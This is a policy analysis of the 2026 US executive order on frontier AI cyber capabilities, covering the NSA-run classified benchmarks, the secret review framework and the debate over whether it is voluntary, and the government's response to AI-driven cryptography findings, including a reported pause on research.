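Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The House Republican Policy Committee similarly warns in its one-page summary of the order that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help.

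Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in May but postponed it. The text he later signed is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), so the delay seems to have changed little.

The government then acted before its own framework existed. In mid-June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used an export control directive to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Both accounts come from 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber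 capabilities.

The framework was due on 1 August. Three days earlier, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that companies still didn't know how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model or whether taking part was really voluntary. On 3 August an official told reporters that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

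The next day officials met more than ten companies to go through the document and told them that the tests would exclude open-weight models for now. The document may have been less finished than described, because people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) reported the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British or Canadian officials who count on four weeks of early access may not get it, and they can't check while the framework is unpublished.

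That autumn, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In August three officials had shared the lead, and nobody had sole charge of the government's dealings with developers. Clayton's appointment could put one person in charge of them, if the other three officials accept it.

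### How the order works

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409. It is about three pages long, and most of the mechanisms it sets up are in Section 3.

The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks for the hacking ability of AI models. They only had to consult the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. A model that reaches a certain level becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves unclear whether the director sets the level or only decides which models reach it. In either case, the director has most of the influence over what the scheme covers.

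A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", organisations such as infrastructure companies that the developer and the government select together. Public release comes after the partners get access, though many accounts describe the government's access as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum for the government's access, so a single day would satisfy the text, and it doesn't specify how long the partners have access before public release.

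The partners' early access is useful to the official concerned with the power stations because it could include grid operators, though nothing guarantees that it will. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and infrastructure operators can pool their work on software flaws. It is supposed to keep them from duplicating scans, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. This may improve security more than the review does, because repairs still protect software when new models are released. The agencies had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse and received no new money for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury hadn't specifically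 requested funding for it for the 2027 budget year.

Staff are also in short supply. The order expands cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that started in December 2025. When Trump signed the order, the programme had brought in ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The end of Section 3 bars agencies from reading that section as authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This limit applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Two weeks later, BIS could therefore require Anthropic to withdraw two models without contradicting the order, though this looked odd beside the word "voluntary".

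The agencies have to "maintain" the benchmarks as well as develop them, so they can move the threshold without a new order, a public notice or a vote. No other way of recalibrating American AI policy is as quick or as hard to check. Suppose the threshold on 1 August was just low enough to include the best closed models. If open models trail by three months, as the British government estimated, the best of them would have reached that level by early November. The NSA might then have raised the threshold because defenders had caught up, or because it was short of testers. Outsiders couldn't tell which, or whether the threshold had moved at all.

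The order also sets no review date, so an agency could keep an outdated threshold for years without missing a deadline. The government would lose little secrecy by announcing the date and direction of each change while keeping the level classified, and by making the threshold expire every six months unless the director renews it.

### What the six links looked like in practice

RAND was already running an exercise on this subject, *Cyber Surprise*, in 2025 and published the scenario about a month before Mythos. In both cases, AI suddenly creates a computer security problem and senior officials have to respond without a ready plan. They differ mostly in who acts first. In RAND's exercise, nobody plays the developer, and the committee only recommends a response. With Mythos, the developer found the problem and responded first by restricting access, and the government spent the next two months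 working out what it wanted to add.

The scenario anticipated the order well, but neither the order nor the Congressional Research Service's explanation of it mentions an exercise, so this is not a documented case of policymakers using one.

Before April, the government had no published indicator and no agreed threshold at which anyone had promised to act. It created both after the event that should have triggered them. Anthropic's decision about its own model prompted the government to act, which worked because Anthropic was cautious and said so publicly. If a developer had released the same model quietly, nothing would have prompted the government to act until somebody used the model in an attack.

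The framework was finished a little under four months after Mythos. If hacking ability doubles every three months, as the length of software tasks did, a trigger would have had to be set at about 40 per cent of the dangerous level (2^(−4/3)) for the framework to be ready in time. Models were probably at that level in December 2025, when the president signed an order against state AI laws. It is hard to believe that a benchmark result would have changed his mind that month.

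Expert assessment is the link with the least public documentation. CAISI was already testing models by agreement with developers, so its staff may well have examined Mythos. But the order cites no assessment, and it moves the decisive judgment to an agency that publishes little.

The NSA also has mixed interests. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA will therefore be checking models for dangers while wanting to use them itself, and it could exploit or report any flaw it finds in foreign software. In 2017 hackers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and other people built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service sees a related risk in the new scheme, because federal computers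 that hold details of every leading model will be an attractive target.

The administration did best at deciding quickly. It produced an order in about two months and a framework in two more, while the EU's AI Act took 40 months. Moving that fast left the scheme with no review, no budget and no published rules.

### Is it voluntary?

Supporters of the scheme think it gets most of the benefit of regulation without the delay. The order's opening section promises to work closely with industry and not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A voluntary scheme needs no act of Congress, and developers may be franker with an agency that can't fine them. Officials can also change the threshold quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

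The scheme depends on companies choosing to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways it could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The exclusion of open-weight models is an example of criteria that are too narrow, because a check before release matters most for those models. Testing closed models gives some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do, but no chance to stop it.

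#### Secrecy

Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria it uses to assess models and the grounds for its export restriction on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to replace the changing instructions with clear public rules. By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy also hurts competition, because the large companies have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

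Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could game a published benchmark or threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. Publishing how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees would not help hackers.

The competitive harm is harder to judge. Developers of open models lose little today from not seeing rules that don't apply to them, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all campaign for open models, attended the August meeting. A small company building a closed model would have the strongest complaint, because it would need to know whether to plan for a month's delay and could find out only by asking the government.

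#### Licensing in practice

Conner's article calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that it amounts to soft compliance, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them.

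The June events are the best evidence for this view, because they show what the government can do to a company, even one that cooperates. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose two products under export control law will not consider the 30-day review optional. The unnamed models in VandeHei's account are weaker evidence, because "pulled back" could mean anything from an order to a suggestion that the company was glad to take.

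If the critics are right, developers face the burdens of licensing without its usual protections. A licensing law normally states what an applicant must show, sets a deadline for the regulator and allows appeals. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company whose model the NSA objects to has to negotiate, and large companies are better at that than small ones.

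The developers disagree about what should replace it. OpenAI wants federal standards that override state laws. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, suggests that states such as California, New York and Illinois first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt nationally. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Companies that favour open weights argue that early limits on models would give a few closed developers a monopoly. Each position suits the company that holds it, although Anthropic also wants the government to have a power that it has already used against the company.

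### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Six months after the order, the government faced a problem that its hacking benchmarks may not have been designed to detect. Much of the internet depends on public-key encryption, which is safe only as long as certain mathematical problems stay hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Large quantum computers could solve some of these problems, so in 2024 the US standards institute published replacements, called *post-quantum* standards, that are based on different mathematics.

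In September, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might break the old encryption systems through better mathematics, without a quantum computer. VandeHei reports that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already told the NSA and CAISI privately that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant problems. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

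On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports both statements and eight large technology companies' support for the faster move.

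The two statements are compatible, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists. In an invented example, a power grid's plans must stay secret for five years, replacing the operator's encryption takes four years, and the first practical attack comes in year eight. Somebody who copies the plans at the end of year four can read them in year eight, a year too soon. If the operator finishes the replacement in three years instead, the plans stay secret for the full five.

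#### The reported pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

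In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies write that they separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, won't publish their methods and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks. They neither confirm nor deny that anybody asked them to stop.

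By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Its claim that it isn't slowing AI could be true even if it had asked two companies to confine one narrow line of research. The NSA probably made the request, but this isn't established, because the sources are anonymous and the agency is secretive.

#### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing a weakness in a system people use, but she opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because experts have attacked it openly for decades, and that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded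 a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her with approval.

Her argument is strongest for research on the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. They include a quantum attack on some structured lattices, but the attack would need an astronomical amount of computing. That is reassuring, and nobody would know it if the researchers had stopped. A pause that covered research on these systems would be a serious mistake, because the world is about to rely on them to protect its secrets.

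The case for pausing research into attacks on the old systems is stronger than she allows. Defenders can already act, because they only need to know which standards to adopt. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Further research would mostly improve attacks that a spy could steal. A pause can't stop a Chinese laboratory from finding the same mathematics independently, as she points out, but it can stop that laboratory from copying it. The value of the months gained depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

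#### Was the response faster?

Outsiders cannot measure how long the government took to respond, because the companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret. If VandeHei is right about the summer, the public warning came at least two months, and perhaps five, after the first reports, which is no faster than the order that followed Mythos. The private response may have been much quicker, and some delay in warning the public was reasonable in this case, since a warning without a remedy would mainly have helped attackers.

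The remedy existed because officials had prepared for quantum computers. The NSA had already set a deadline of 1 January for its post-quantum requirements (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so the advisory only had to speed up a plan that operators knew about. The preparation turned out to be a no-regret action. The government had no such plan for Mythos and had to invent a scheme from scratch.

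The reported pause was improvised. No public rule provided for it, and no public document gives an end date. A plan prepared in advance could fit on one page. It would specify which research should stop and which research on replacement standards should continue, limit the pause to 90 days, and require the NSA to explain any extension to the congressional intelligence committees.
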